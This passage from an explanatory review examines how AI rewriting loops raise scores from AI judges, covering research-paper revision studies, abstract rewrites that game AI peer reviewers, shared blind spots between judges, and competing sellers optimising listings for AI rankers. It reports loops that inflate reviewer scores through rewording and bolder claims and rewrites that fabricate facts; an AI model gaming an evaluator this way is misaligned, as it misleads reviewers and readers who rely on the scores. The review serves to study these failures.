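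The small losses in accuracy may not be real. When translators compared DeepSeek's original and refined translations side by side, they preferred the refined one for accuracy 50 per cent of the time and the original 16 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. For fluency, they preferred the refined one 76 per cent of the time and the original 2 per cent.

No score guided those edits, so the experiment can't show what happens when an editor revises text to satisfy a judge. One variant came closer by having the model list the errors in its translation before revising it. For every model, this improved the translators' overall score less than the simple instruction did, though the difference was negligible for GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek, the gain was 1.7 points, compared with 7.8 for the simple instruction. Tan and colleagues also compared the models' lists of errors with those of a separate AI judge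 and found little overlap in the details.

Other recent human checks cover even less of a loop. *CraftAlign* (2026) asks people to pick the story that reads most like human writing from a human story, an AI draft and three separate revisions of that draft. The researchers added human reviewers because the model that scored the revisions had also chosen the guidance for them, a good reason that would apply to most rewriting loops. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), specialists compared original answers with refined ones. Of those who preferred an answer revised after a critique, 52 per cent thought it needed no further work, against 42 per cent of those who preferred the original, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) repeatedly refines scientific abstracts, but it uses a Gemini judge instead of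 human readers.

### How many readers it takes

Comparing human grades with the score that guided the edits can show whether the score is rising without an improvement in the writing. The essay experiment makes this comparison directly, and the Yoruba check makes it with one rater at two points in time. Because people disagree about writing, detecting small changes in quality takes many human grades.

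Suppose graders' marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of ten. The average of three graders then has a standard error of about 0.87, and the difference between two versions' averages has a standard error of about 1.22. Averaging over 23 essays reduces this to about 0.26. An experiment of that size could reliably detect a fall of somewhat more than half a point, but could easily miss one of a quarter of a point. Combining all four history settings would help, but less than using four times as many essays, because the settings share the same originals.

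The toaster shop has only one description to test. In the invented run at the start, the shoppers' rating fell from 6.8 to 6.5 between rounds 3 and 4. If shoppers' ratings vary as much as the essay marks assumed here, the shop would need about 200 shoppers per version for a gap of 0.3 to be twice its standard error. It would need fewer if each shopper rated both versions, but real shoppers see only one, and comparing the two side by side may draw attention to differences they would not otherwise notice.

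Even a large panel may not consist of the people the text is written for. Freelance graders may judge writing differently from admissions officers, and crop scientists may judge advice differently from the farmers who would have to follow it. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the real test would be whether farmers use the advice and what happens in their fields. For a product description, sales and returns would be a better test than opinions about the prose, but a small shop may have to wait months for enough sales or returns to judge by.

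None of these experiments includes a ranker choosing among competitors. The essay judge marks each essay alone, while the toaster's score depends on nine other listings. The toaster's ranker also has no rubric that shoppers helped to write. The ranker's preferences could differ from shoppers' preferences more than GPT-3.5's differed from the graders', or the facts shoppers want could be the ones that raise a listing's rank. Ratings of essays and farming advice can't show which is more likely, or what happens once the other nine sellers start running loops too.

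## Rewriting loops checked by a second AI judge

Human grades are slow and expensive to collect, so several recent studies use a second AI model as the held-out judge. In the best result for long loops, Vats and colleagues revised 30 research papers over five rounds, and both the AI reviewer that guided the revisions and a separate one gave the later versions higher scores. This is evidence against the claim that repeated rewriting always ends in decline.

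### Thirty papers, five rounds

All 30 papers had been submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, which rejected 25 and accepted the other five as borderline cases. In the main version of the experiment, the conference's human reviews guided the first revision. After that, an AI reviewer read each new manuscript, searched the earlier literature, and returned a score with a numbered list of weaknesses. The system that revised the code, experiments and text kept its full history, but the reviewer saw only the current manuscript, so a long shared conversation could not sway the reviewer as it had swayed the essay judge. Each paper took about nine hours and cost $65.

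The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 out of ten for the originals to 6.53 for each paper's best revision. The average from Stanford Reviewer, the separate system, rose from 5.50 to 6.15. Vats and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop improved the papers and did not just fit them to one reviewer.

Choosing each paper's highest-scoring revision inflates the gain, because of the optimiser's curse. Suppose the revisions were no better than the originals, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of five revision scores would still average 1.16 points above the original's score, which happens to equal the reported gain.

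An error of that size is plausible. Vats and colleagues list every score for ten randomly chosen papers, and the scores of a paper's five revisions typically have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. One paper scored 7 as submitted, then 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. Some of this variation must come from real changes to the papers, but probably not all of it.

| Version | Reviewer's average score, ten papers |
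|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 |
| Revision 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

For these ten papers, keep-best appears to gain 1.3 points and keep-last gains 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.4. Vats and colleagues say the average over all 30 papers rises steadily, which is better evidence than the peak scores.

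The paper's wording leaves unclear whether the guiding reviewer's scores or Stanford Reviewer's own scores were used to choose the best versions. If the guiding reviewer's were used, luck is a weaker explanation for Stanford Reviewer's gain of 0.65 points, since a version that gets a lucky score from one system need not get one from the other. If Stanford Reviewer's own scores were used, its gain is inflated too.

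Vats and colleagues also ran a control in which the revising system received, in every round, the same general request to criticise its own paper instead of a review. Those papers improved much less. That could mean the reviews were useful, or that the system learned from them what this particular reviewer scores highly. Stanford Reviewer's scores for the control papers would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not collect them.

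The best reason to believe the improvement is real is that the loop resolved 128 of 150 problems of execution, such as a missing comparison or an unsupported claim, but only 2 of 18 complaints about the idea itself. The loop had instructions to leave the central idea alone, and the reviewer kept objecting to it. The researchers looked up the earlier work cited in 14 of the remaining objections and found it real and relevant. If better prose could easily win the reviewer over, it would probably have dropped more of these objections.

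However, Vats and colleagues report no human ratings of the revised papers. They did compare their reviewer's scores with human ratings of several hundred other ICLR papers and found a correlation of 0.57. Landesberg's results show that a judge can match human ratings that well across different texts and still be poor at choosing between versions of the same text.

### Higher scores with the same experiments

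Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, ran a similar loop that was not allowed to improve the research. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the description of the method. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

Each run started with three AI reviews of the original paper and lasted up to eight rounds. In each round, an agent listed the reviewers' recurring complaints, chose from more than 20 presentation tactics, edited the best version so far and got three new reviews. Another model compared the old and new reviews. The loop kept the new version only if the praise had grown, the criticism had not become much harsher, and a combined score beat the current best.

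| AI reviewer | Original | After the loop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 |

The average gain was 1.21 points out of ten, and about three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point. Noise can't explain much of this gain. When a model reviewed the same version three times, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28, depending on the model. With errors that small, picking the best of eight versions by their average score over three reviews would inflate the gain by about a quarter of a point at most.

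One paper in the study proposed a new measure and tested it on two datasets. The reviewer gave it a score of 3 and complained that two datasets were too few for a leading conference. The rewriting loop then changed the text to call the same two datasets "complementary data regimes". The next review cited that phrase as a strength, softened the complaint, and gave the paper a 6.

Tactics that changed how the reviewer understood a paper worked better than polishing. The loop accepted 49.3 per cent of the rounds that repositioned the paper against earlier work, compared with 27.8 per cent of those that polished sentences. The reviews became more positive about strengths in 86.1 per cent of rounds, but harsher about weaknesses in 31.6 per cent.

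Some of the gain may be deserved, since a clearer paper is a better paper. The loop may also have changed the content. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and only 20 pairs met the researchers' threshold for having the same scientific content. The experimental set-up scored 1.93 out of 2 for similarity, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97. A bolder claim based on the same experiments doesn't make a paper stronger, and may make it worse. The annotators judged only similarity, so no human judged which versions were better.

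Yang and colleagues also report that scores levelled off around 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, and that most of the gain came in the first few rounds. This resembles the ten-round curve for web articles. A score can rise quickly and then level off even when the loop adds no new evidence, so this pattern does not show that the early gains were real.

### Weaknesses that judges share

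After optimising papers for one reviewer, Yang and colleagues showed a subset of them to the other two.

| Loop optimised for | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

The gain averaged 1.42 points when the same model guided the loop and scored the result, and 0.88 when a different model did the scoring. The result depended heavily on which company made the second model. When each of two Claude models scored papers optimised for the other, the average gain was 1.50, compared with about 1.74 when each scored papers optimised for itself, so the check removed little of the inflation. When Claude scored papers optimised for GPT, or the reverse, the average gain was 0.57, about 40 per cent of the 1.42 points seen when the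 same model did both jobs.

The earlier notation helps to show what a second judge can measure. Split the first judge's lasting error $b_t$ into a part $c_t$ that the second judge shares and a part $u_t$ that it does not. Ignoring noise, over a whole run the two judges' scores change by

$$\Delta S_{\text{first}} = \Delta Q + \Delta c + \Delta u, \qquad \Delta S_{\text{second}} = \Delta Q + \Delta c,$$

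assuming that the loop has no reason to exploit errors peculiar to the second judge. Subtracting one from the other gives $\Delta u$, the inflation that only the first judge is prone to. But no comparison of the two scores can separate $\Delta Q$, the real improvement, from $\Delta c$, the shared error.

In the presentation-only experiment, $\Delta Q$ should be small, so most of the 0.57 points is probably shared error. The 30 revised papers had a similar gain of 0.65 from Stanford Reviewer. Those revisions included new experiments, so the gain may well be real, but two reviewers with a common weakness could have produced the same agreement. Agreement with human readers is stronger evidence because people are less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

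Even a small edit can exploit a shared weakness. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the abstract, about 3.5 per cent of a typical paper. Their loop ran for five steps, usually trying four abstracts at each and choosing between them by their average score across six AI reviews. The researchers then collected eight reviews of each paper before and after the rewrite. With the best of three rewriting strategies, scores rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38 per cent of 80 rejected papers. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

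When another model did the reviewing, fewer papers gained, but the ones that did gained about as much. The average gain makes the effect look more transferable than it is, because it leaves out the papers whose scores did not rise. For two of the strategies, the eight scores were also closer together after the rewrite, so someone who relied on repeated scoring would have more confidence in a score that had become less accurate.

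*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers from several model families preferred machine-written papers, a preference people did not share. The study simulated a conference with 100 human papers and a matching set written by language models. To save time, the writing system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. A reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 still scored the machine-written paper higher in 66 per cent of the pairs and the human one higher in 26 per cent. Reviewers built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also favoured the machine-written papers.

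Human annotators then compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in AI score, and chose the human-written paper 56.7 per cent of the time and the machine-written one 33.3 per cent. The AI reviewer was most likely to have made a large error on these pairs, so people and AI reviewers probably disagree less on a typical pair. But checking with the other AI reviewers could not have revealed the problem, because they had the same bias.

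### Revisions that helped, and how much of the help was feedback

The same simulation offers some evidence that revision works. Papers that scored below 6 were revised using the AI reviews, for up to five further rounds. The first revision raised the scores of human-written papers from 5.66 to 6.02 and those of machine-written papers from 5.79 to 6.09. Every machine-written paper had passed after two revisions, but 5 per cent of the human-written papers still had not passed after five.

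Some of the rise in scores would be expected even if the papers had not improved. The simulation sent back only papers with low scores. Some of these had just been unlucky and would tend to score higher the second time, which is the optimiser's curse in reverse. A paper also left the simulation as soon as it passed, so it needed only one lucky score.

Human annotators checked whether revisions of 22 machine-written papers had fixed the problems raised in the reviews. They set aside 56 problems that no change of wording could solve. Of the other 174 problems, 81 (about 47 per cent) had improved. This is better evidence than the scores because people compared the relevant paragraphs, but it doesn't cover any new problems the revisions created elsewhere in the papers.

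Results with more recent models are similar. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models each write a data science project, with code and a short paper, and revise it twice. Each model also graded projects by all seven, using a rubric of 26 items. The average grade rose from 59 per cent to 76 per cent over the three submissions. The first revision added 13 percentage points and the second 5.

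When a rubric item had lost marks and the writer changed the relevant file, the item's mark rose in 47 per cent of cases and fell in 6 per cent. The edits may not explain all of this difference, because some items had lost marks through bad luck and those with very low marks had little room to fall. To know how much the edits contributed, one would also need the figures for items whose files stayed the same.

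Grading noise made it hard to tell whether a particular project had improved. When the same model graded the same final submission three times, its grades differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half the changes in grade after the second revision were no larger than this noise, although the average grade across all projects rose.

Alexander also had the writers revise their projects without feedback, with the same time and number of actions. Graders other than the writer gave the final versions 65 per cent on average, compared with 73 per cent with feedback. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak writer that feedback helped a great deal, the averages were 74 and 78 per cent. For the strongest writer, Claude Opus 5.5, they were 93 and 94 per cent. Much of the apparent benefit of a judge's advice may therefore come from having more time to work.

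In one check, a program ran each project from scratch and recorded whether the code worked and the paper compiled, with no AI judge involved. At first, 73 per cent of projects passed. After two revisions, 79 per cent passed with feedback and 80 per cent without. With feedback, writers repaired more of the broken projects but also broke more of the working ones.

The graders also shared blind spots. Alexander took one successful project, planted seven faults in it one at a time, and had every model grade each copy. The only fault that substantially affected the score was replacing the real data with simulated data, which the rubric lists as grounds for an overall mark of zero. This was a small test, since it used only one project. The seven graders came from five developers, and six of them ranked projects in a broadly similar order, so their agreement could easily have been mistaken for accuracy.

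### Correcting the judge

The obvious remedy for a judge's weakness is to correct it using human labels. Wahi's engineering account, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives a reason to do so, as it describes an agent that had converged on what its judge rewarded. It also describes six rounds of tuning a judge against 54 expert-labelled code repositories, in which rounds two to five brought no improvement.

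With 54 labels, small improvements are also hard to detect. If the judge agrees with the experts on about 80 per cent of the repositories, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and changing the verdict on one repository moves the agreement rate by almost 2. Reusing the same labels in every round recreates the problem that the tuning was meant to solve, because the judge can adapt to those 54 cases without getting better at others. Tuning the judge therefore requires its own held-out set.

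### When a second judge is informative

The toaster shop would learn most from a second judge built on a different developer's model. In the presentation-only experiment, a sibling model gave the optimised papers a gain nearly as large as the original reviewer did, while a model from another developer gave them less than half as much. That gain was still well above zero, so the shop's two judges would probably still share some errors.

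The second judge should also read each description in a new session, without the earlier drafts, scores or comments, as the essay experiment suggests. That isn't enough on its own, because the reviewers in the presentation-only study scored each paper separately and the loop still raised their scores.

What the shop asks the second judge matters just as much. If it asks "How good is this description?", the second judge may reward the same phrasing as the first. The shop could instead give it the manufacturer's specifications and ask whether the description states the slot width, the wattage and the length of the guarantee correctly, since rewording can't make a wrong slot width right. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend scoring a paper's science independently of its writing. The shop still needs people to judge things shoppers value that a list of facts can't cover, such as whether the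 description is pleasant to read.

The shop can also test how much error its judges share. It can run the loop on the toaster description while barring the editor from adding, removing or changing any fact, then show the result to the second judge. If the ordinary loop raises the second judge's score by 1.0 and the wording-only loop raises it by 0.6, only about 0.4 can be attributed to better information. The other 0.6 could come from clearer writing or shared error, and a few shoppers who read both versions could help show which.

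## Simulations with competing writers and full search pipelines

The toaster shop's loop tests each description against nine listings that never change, and the ranker reads every version. On a real marketplace, other sellers can rewrite their listings too, and an earlier search stage selects the ten products the ranker reads. Competitors' rewrites or exclusion at the earlier stage can eliminate a gain that the loop measured correctly, even if the ranker never changes.

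### Ten sellers and one ranking

When the toaster moves from seventh place to fourth, the three listings it passes each drop one place. The gains and losses always cancel, because the ten places always average 5.5. If all ten sellers rewrite their listings, some listings may rise and others fall, but the average gain is zero, however good the rewrites are.

A simple model shows how the gain from rewriting shrinks as more sellers do it. Suppose ten equally good toasters start in random order, a rewritten listing beats an unedited one 60 per cent of the time, and two listings of the same kind each win half the time. On average, a seller who rewrites then gains 0.1 places for each rival who hasn't, and a seller who doesn't loses 0.1 places for each rival who has.

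| Sellers who rewrite | Average change for those who rewrite | Average change for those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

Rewriting can move the shop from 0 to +0.9 if none of its nine rivals has rewritten, and from −0.9 to 0 if all of them have. The gain is 0.9 places in both cases, so the shop always has a reason to rewrite. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because once all ten sellers have paid for their rewrites, they are back at 0 and worse off than if nobody had started.

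A score can also fall because of competition. If the toaster drops from third place to sixth over a month, its description may be as good as ever. The shop can check by scoring an old version against the current rivals. If the old version has dropped too, the rivals are probably the cause.

### Gains as more writers join in

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how gains change as more authors use the same technique. It has about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering product recommendations and question answering. GPT-4o-mini rewrote documents once, using fixed techniques such as adding statistics or simplifying the language. In the main experiment, the same model then answered each query with citations, and the score was how many places earlier it cited the document after the rewrite.

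Most recipes did little even when only one author used them. Of 54 combinations of recipe and subject area, three produced a statistically significant gain. The largest average gain, 0.36 places for retail products, came from putting a summary written for language models at the top of the description. With that recipe, 61 per cent of products kept their place, 26 per cent rose and 13 per cent fell. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers instead, no recipe produced a significant gain. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

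The researchers then raised the number of products using the two best recipes from one in ten to all ten. The average gain per adopter fell steadily and approached zero at full adoption. Arithmetic explains the lack of gain at full adoption but not the steady fall before it. In a full ranking of ten, nine adopters can gain an average of up to 0.5 places if the remaining product drops to the bottom, so a gain of 0.36 could in principle have lasted until nearly every product had adopted the recipe.

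Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, ran a similar test with five web pages per query, rewriting from zero to all four of a page's rivals. They measured the page's share of the words in the answer, giving earlier sentences more weight. An equal share would be 20 per cent.

| What happened to the page | Share with unedited rivals | Share averaged over the five levels of competition |
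|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.03 | 17.99 |
| Added statistics | 23.08 | 21.65 |
| AgenticGEO | 27.95 | 25.20 |
| Competitor-aware rewriting | 32.62 | 29.93 |

The unedited page's share fell as its rivals were rewritten. When all four rivals had been rewritten, even pages edited with a single recipe scored below 20.03, the share an untouched page had before any rewriting. But rewriting kept nearly all of its advantage over doing nothing. Adding statistics gained 3.05 points with unedited rivals and 3.66 on average under competition. For AgenticGEO, the loop with a small critic model described earlier, the gains were 7.92 and 7.21. This is close to what the toaster model predicts.

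In Sourirajan and colleagues' own method, competitor-aware rewriting, a trained model reads the query and all five pages, then chooses a combination of 15 editing strategies for its page. The page's share fell by 11.4 per cent between no competition and full competition, the smallest decline of any method they tested.

That high share came with lower ratings on some other measures. Without competition, an AI judge's faithfulness rating fell from 8.29 for the unedited page to 4.90, and attribution accuracy fell from 6.15 to 4.18. Coverage of key points rose from 6.60 to 7.48. Sourirajan and colleagues argue that some loss of faithfulness is expected, because any departure from the original page lowers these ratings, even a useful addition. They acknowledge that the ratings don't distinguish verifiable additions from invented ones.

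Both studies show what happens as the number of competitors grows, but each author rewrites only once, so neither study shows the effect of repeated rounds.

### Contests with several rounds

Researchers were studying repeated contests between authors before language models could take part. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (Bardas, Mordo and colleagues, 2025) describes competitions that Raifer and colleagues published in 2017. Five or six students wrote documents for the same query, and a program whose workings they didn't know ranked the documents. The students saw the ranking after each round and could revise for the next. A common tactic in such contests is to copy from documents that have ranked highly.

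Bardas and colleagues entered a language model, GPT-4o, in contests of this kind, and tried many combinations of prompt and randomness setting. They first used records of past contests, replacing one student's next document with the model's rewrite, so the other students could not respond to it. They then ran live contests, in which students could respond. They measured each rise as a fraction of the largest possible rise, so a document that climbs from fourth place to second scores 0.67, because it rose two places out of a possible three.

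With the two best combinations, the model scored between 0.24 and 0.35 in the recorded contests, but only 0.10 and 0.05 in the live ones. Part of the drop may well be because rivals in the live contests could respond. However, the recorded tests left out documents already in first place, which can only fall, while the model's document may sometimes have already been first in a live contest. The live contests also used different queries, and each had only two or three students, alongside one or two documents that never changed.

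In the live contests, human annotators judged 82 per cent of the model's documents to be of acceptable quality when it used one of the two prompts, compared with 93 per cent of those by the students it competed against. With the other prompt, the figures were 91 per cent for the model and 73 per cent for the students. The model's documents were relevant to the query more often than the students'. In these contests, the model's higher ranks didn't consistently come with worse writing, but the figures are averages over three rounds, so they can't show a trend.

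Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, train language models for ranking contests. Competitors start from the same document, revise it at the same time and see only the resulting ranking. The trained models beat models that were only prompted, even with ranking programs not used in training. A shop that runs an ordinary rewriting loop could therefore face rivals whose models were trained against many opponents.

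### Twenty rounds of copying the winners

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated rewriting by many authors with a separate judge of quality. Its lead author, Qianwen Gao, is not the Leo Gao who led the reward-model experiments described earlier. The simulation used C-SEO Bench documents from six subject areas, with 20 queries per area and five to ten documents per query. It ran for 20 rounds, each with up to four stages.

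In the ranking stage, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times in shuffled order, and the program averages the results. A statistical model compares the top 10 per cent of documents with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as word count, headings, quotations and similarity to the query. It picks the five features that best distinguish the two groups and uses the top group's average on each as a target. These targets form the winning profile.

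In the rewriting stage of each round, every document outside the top 10 per cent has about a 29 per cent chance of being rewritten. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites the chosen documents to bring them closer to the targets, with instructions to keep the facts. The new version replaces the old one whether or not it ranks higher, unless its length has changed by more than half. A document that never reaches the top 10 per cent is rewritten about six times in 20 rounds.

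In the evaluation stage, Claude Haiku 4.5 rates each document every five rounds, from 1 to 5, for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. These ratings never influence the rewriting. The researchers then calculate the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its rated quality. A value of 1 would mean that closer documents were always rated higher, and 0 would mean no relationship.

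| Subject area | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Change | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.018 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

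The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. Quality changed little in most of them, but it rose by 0.11 in Retail and fell by 0.18 in Books, where the correlation fell least.

The result therefore shows a score becoming less informative, not texts getting worse. Suppose the better toaster listings tend to have about 200 words and four headings, because careful sellers write that way. Other sellers then copy both features. Their listings may be no worse than before, but shoppers can no longer use length and headings to recognise a careful seller. This is the form of Goodhart's law in which people copy a sign of quality without its cause.

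The documents didn't become much more alike, although the framework's full name is Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation. Average similarity among documents within a query rose slightly in five areas and fell slightly in Retail. Sellers can copy each other's headings and paragraph lengths while still writing about different products.

### How firm the CHASE result is

Before any rewriting, closeness to the winning profile had an average correlation of only 0.122 with quality across the six areas, so it accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the quality ranking. It was a slightly poorer guide to quality after rewriting.

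Most of the decline came early. The average correlation across the six areas was 0.068 after five rounds, 0.054 after ten, 0.072 after fifteen and 0.054 after twenty. A document that stayed outside the top group had gone through only one or two rewrites by round five. Individual areas fluctuated a good deal. News stood at 0.191 after fifteen rounds, above where it had started, then dropped to 0.060. If the simulation had ended at round fifteen, the correlation would have fallen in five areas instead of six.

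With 100 to 200 documents per area, a correlation this close to zero has a standard error of roughly 0.07 to 0.10. The researchers measured changes more precisely than this by comparing the same documents over time and averaging five runs, but a change in one area is still weak evidence. The fall in all six areas is stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance only once in 64 times if rises and falls were equally likely.

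Gao and colleagues ran two controls to test whether copying the winners caused the decline. In one, they froze the documents and repeated only the ranking and the measurement of features. The similarity between documents stayed exactly the same, as it had to when no document changed. They don't report the correlation with quality for these runs, which would have shown how far it drifts without rewriting.

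The other control is more useful. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote the documents as before, but towards randomly chosen targets.

| Subject area | Correlation when copying winners | Correlation with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 0.096 → 0.097 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 0.009 → 0.023 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 0.221 → 0.185 |

In each area, the correlation fell more when authors copied the winners than when they used random targets. The researchers conclude that the decline is associated with ranking-derived targets rather than with rewriting in general. The news results support this best, although about a third of the decline there also appeared with random targets.

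The Debate result is much less convincing, because the two sets of runs already differed by 0.095 before any rewriting. That gap is larger than the whole decline in four of the six areas. The runs with random targets also ended with a lower correlation than the runs that copied winners. In a third set of Debate runs, with a constant chance of rewriting, the correlation started at 0.050 and fell to −0.049. The starting value apparently depends a lot on chance, and only three areas had a random-target control.

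The program also chooses the winning profile's five features afresh each round, so the correlations at rounds 0 and 20 may describe closeness to quite different profiles. Matching the profile isn't the same as ranking highly either, because Gemini reads the whole text and may reward a clear explanation that none of the 25 features captures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured features could account for part of the decline. Correlating Gemini's ranking directly with the quality ratings would have avoided this problem.

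Three human annotators rated the quality of 60 documents, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with Haiku's. Haiku's ratings are therefore good enough to show a large fall in quality, but small changes could go undetected.

Invented facts may be one such change. Another model checked 3,472 rewrites and found fabrication in 3.4 per cent. The rate of problems didn't rise over the rounds, which the researchers take as a sign that errors weren't accumulating. But the check compared each rewrite with the version just before it, so a fact invented in round four would count as part of the source in round five. If each rewrite carries an independent 3.4 per cent risk, a document rewritten six times has about a 19 per cent chance of containing at least one fabrication.

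The simulation uses rank as a stand-in for visibility. In a test of this assumption, a document cited in the generated answer ranked above an uncited one about 85 per cent of the time. But Gemini produced both the rankings and the answers, so the agreement might be weaker in a search engine that uses separate models.

### Losing before the ranker reads the text

All these experiments guarantee the rewritten text a place among the documents that the ranker or answering model reads, but a search engine does not. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens without that guarantee, using a complete search pipeline with 171,003 web pages and 2,700 queries across nine subject areas.

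The pipeline starts with a keyword search, which finds passages that share words with the query. A reranking model then picks the top ten, and GPT-5-mini uses them to write an answer with citations. For each query, the researchers chose a page that had reached the top ten and rewrote it without using the query. They put the new version back in the collection and ran the search again.

The table shows results for edits to the body text only. AutoGEO, one of the ten methods, rewrites pages using rules learned from what generative engines tend to cite.

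| Stage | Before rewriting | After rewriting, average of ten methods | After rewriting with AutoGEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 20 after keyword search | 58% | 53% | 37% |
| In the top 10 after reranking | 100% | 84% | 58% |
| Cited in the answer | 50% | 47% | 39% |

In relative terms, the average rewrite cut presence in the top 20 by about 9 per cent, presence in the top ten by 16 per cent and citations by 6 per cent. AutoGEO did much worse, yet it raised the page's share of the answer from 20.03 to 27.16 when Sourirajan and colleagues tested it with the page always supplied to the answering model.

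These results are compatible, because a page has to reach the answering model before the model can cite it:

$$\Pr(\text{cited}) = \Pr(\text{in the top ten}) \times \Pr(\text{cited, if in the top ten}).$$

Before rewriting, the page was always in the top ten, and the model cited it half the time. After rewriting with AutoGEO, the page was in the top ten 58 per cent of the time and cited 39 per cent of the time, so the model must have cited it in about 67 per cent of the cases where it saw it. The model was therefore more likely to cite the page when it saw it, but the page still lost more than a fifth of its citations because it was in the top ten less often. At the 67 per cent rate, it would have had to stay in the top ten about three-quarters of the time to be cited as often as before.

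Selection probably explains some of the apparent improvement from 50 to 67 per cent. The pages that stayed in the top ten after a rewrite were likely the most relevant ones, which the model might have cited more often anyway.

Keyword search explains much of the early loss. In one example, a rewrite replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines", which few people would search for. AutoGEO also tends to make pages much longer, which dilutes the words they share with the query. The reranking model dropped pages for other reasons. It ranked pages higher if they answered the query near the top, and lower if they strayed into topics outside the query. If an editor opens the toaster article with a history of toast, the article could lose places even if the cleaning instructions stay the same.

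### What the pipeline losses depend on

The fall from 100 to 84 per cent is partly due to the design, because every page started in the top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out but not bring a new one in. Even a harmless edit will move some pages from tenth place to eleventh, as happened to 5.8 per cent of them. A fairer test would also include rewrites of pages that had just missed the top ten. The top-20 and citation figures could have risen as well as fallen, so their fall is better evidence of harm.

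The type of search matters too. When Kim and colleagues replaced the keyword search with one that compares meanings, the average loss of presence in the top 20 shrank from 9 to 2 per cent. With a combination of the two, the loss was 5 per cent. AutoGEO's loss fell from 36 to 2 per cent when keyword search was replaced. Its poor overall result may therefore reflect keyword search more than generative engines in general.

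A rewrite can also help a page through the early stages. When the researchers edited only the title, headings, summary and machine-readable labels, presence in the top 20 rose by 22 per cent and citations by 2 per cent, although presence in the top ten still fell. They then designed a method for all the stages, which put key terms in the headings and the main claim at the start of the text, and citations rose from 50 to 58 per cent. They based the method on findings from the same benchmark, so it may do less well elsewhere.

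Shopping was the only subject area in which every method Kim and colleagues compared reduced citations. They suggest that product pages are often already well organised, and that rewriting moves them away from the casual language shoppers use. The toaster shop therefore has reason to measure its listing's chance of reaching the ranker before running many rounds of rewriting aimed at the ranker alone.

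Earlier stages also affect a page's position in the list that the answering model reads. When Puerto and colleagues moved a retail product to the top of that list without changing its text, the model cited it 2.77 places earlier on average, compared with 0.36 for the best rewrite. A rewrite that improves the text but moves the page down from the top of the list could easily do more harm than good.

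Tests with a fixed list of documents are still valid for measuring how the model responds to a page it has already received, as the first loop on the toaster listing does. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every evaluation state how edited sources reach the model, since supplying them directly and sending them through retrieval are different conditions.

Kim and colleagues rewrote each page only once, so they can't show whether the losses accumulate. The losses might accumulate if each round moves the wording further from what people type. A rewriting loop could detect the losses and reject the edits that caused them if it ran the whole pipeline each round, but not if it always handed the page to the ranker.

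### Live search engines

A round-by-round test on a live search engine would include competing authors and every stage of the pipeline. Martinez's survey of 45 studies, which covers work up to July 2026, describes no such test. It also finds no technique with an effect that holds over time and across several platforms, either on whether people discover a page or on what they do afterwards.

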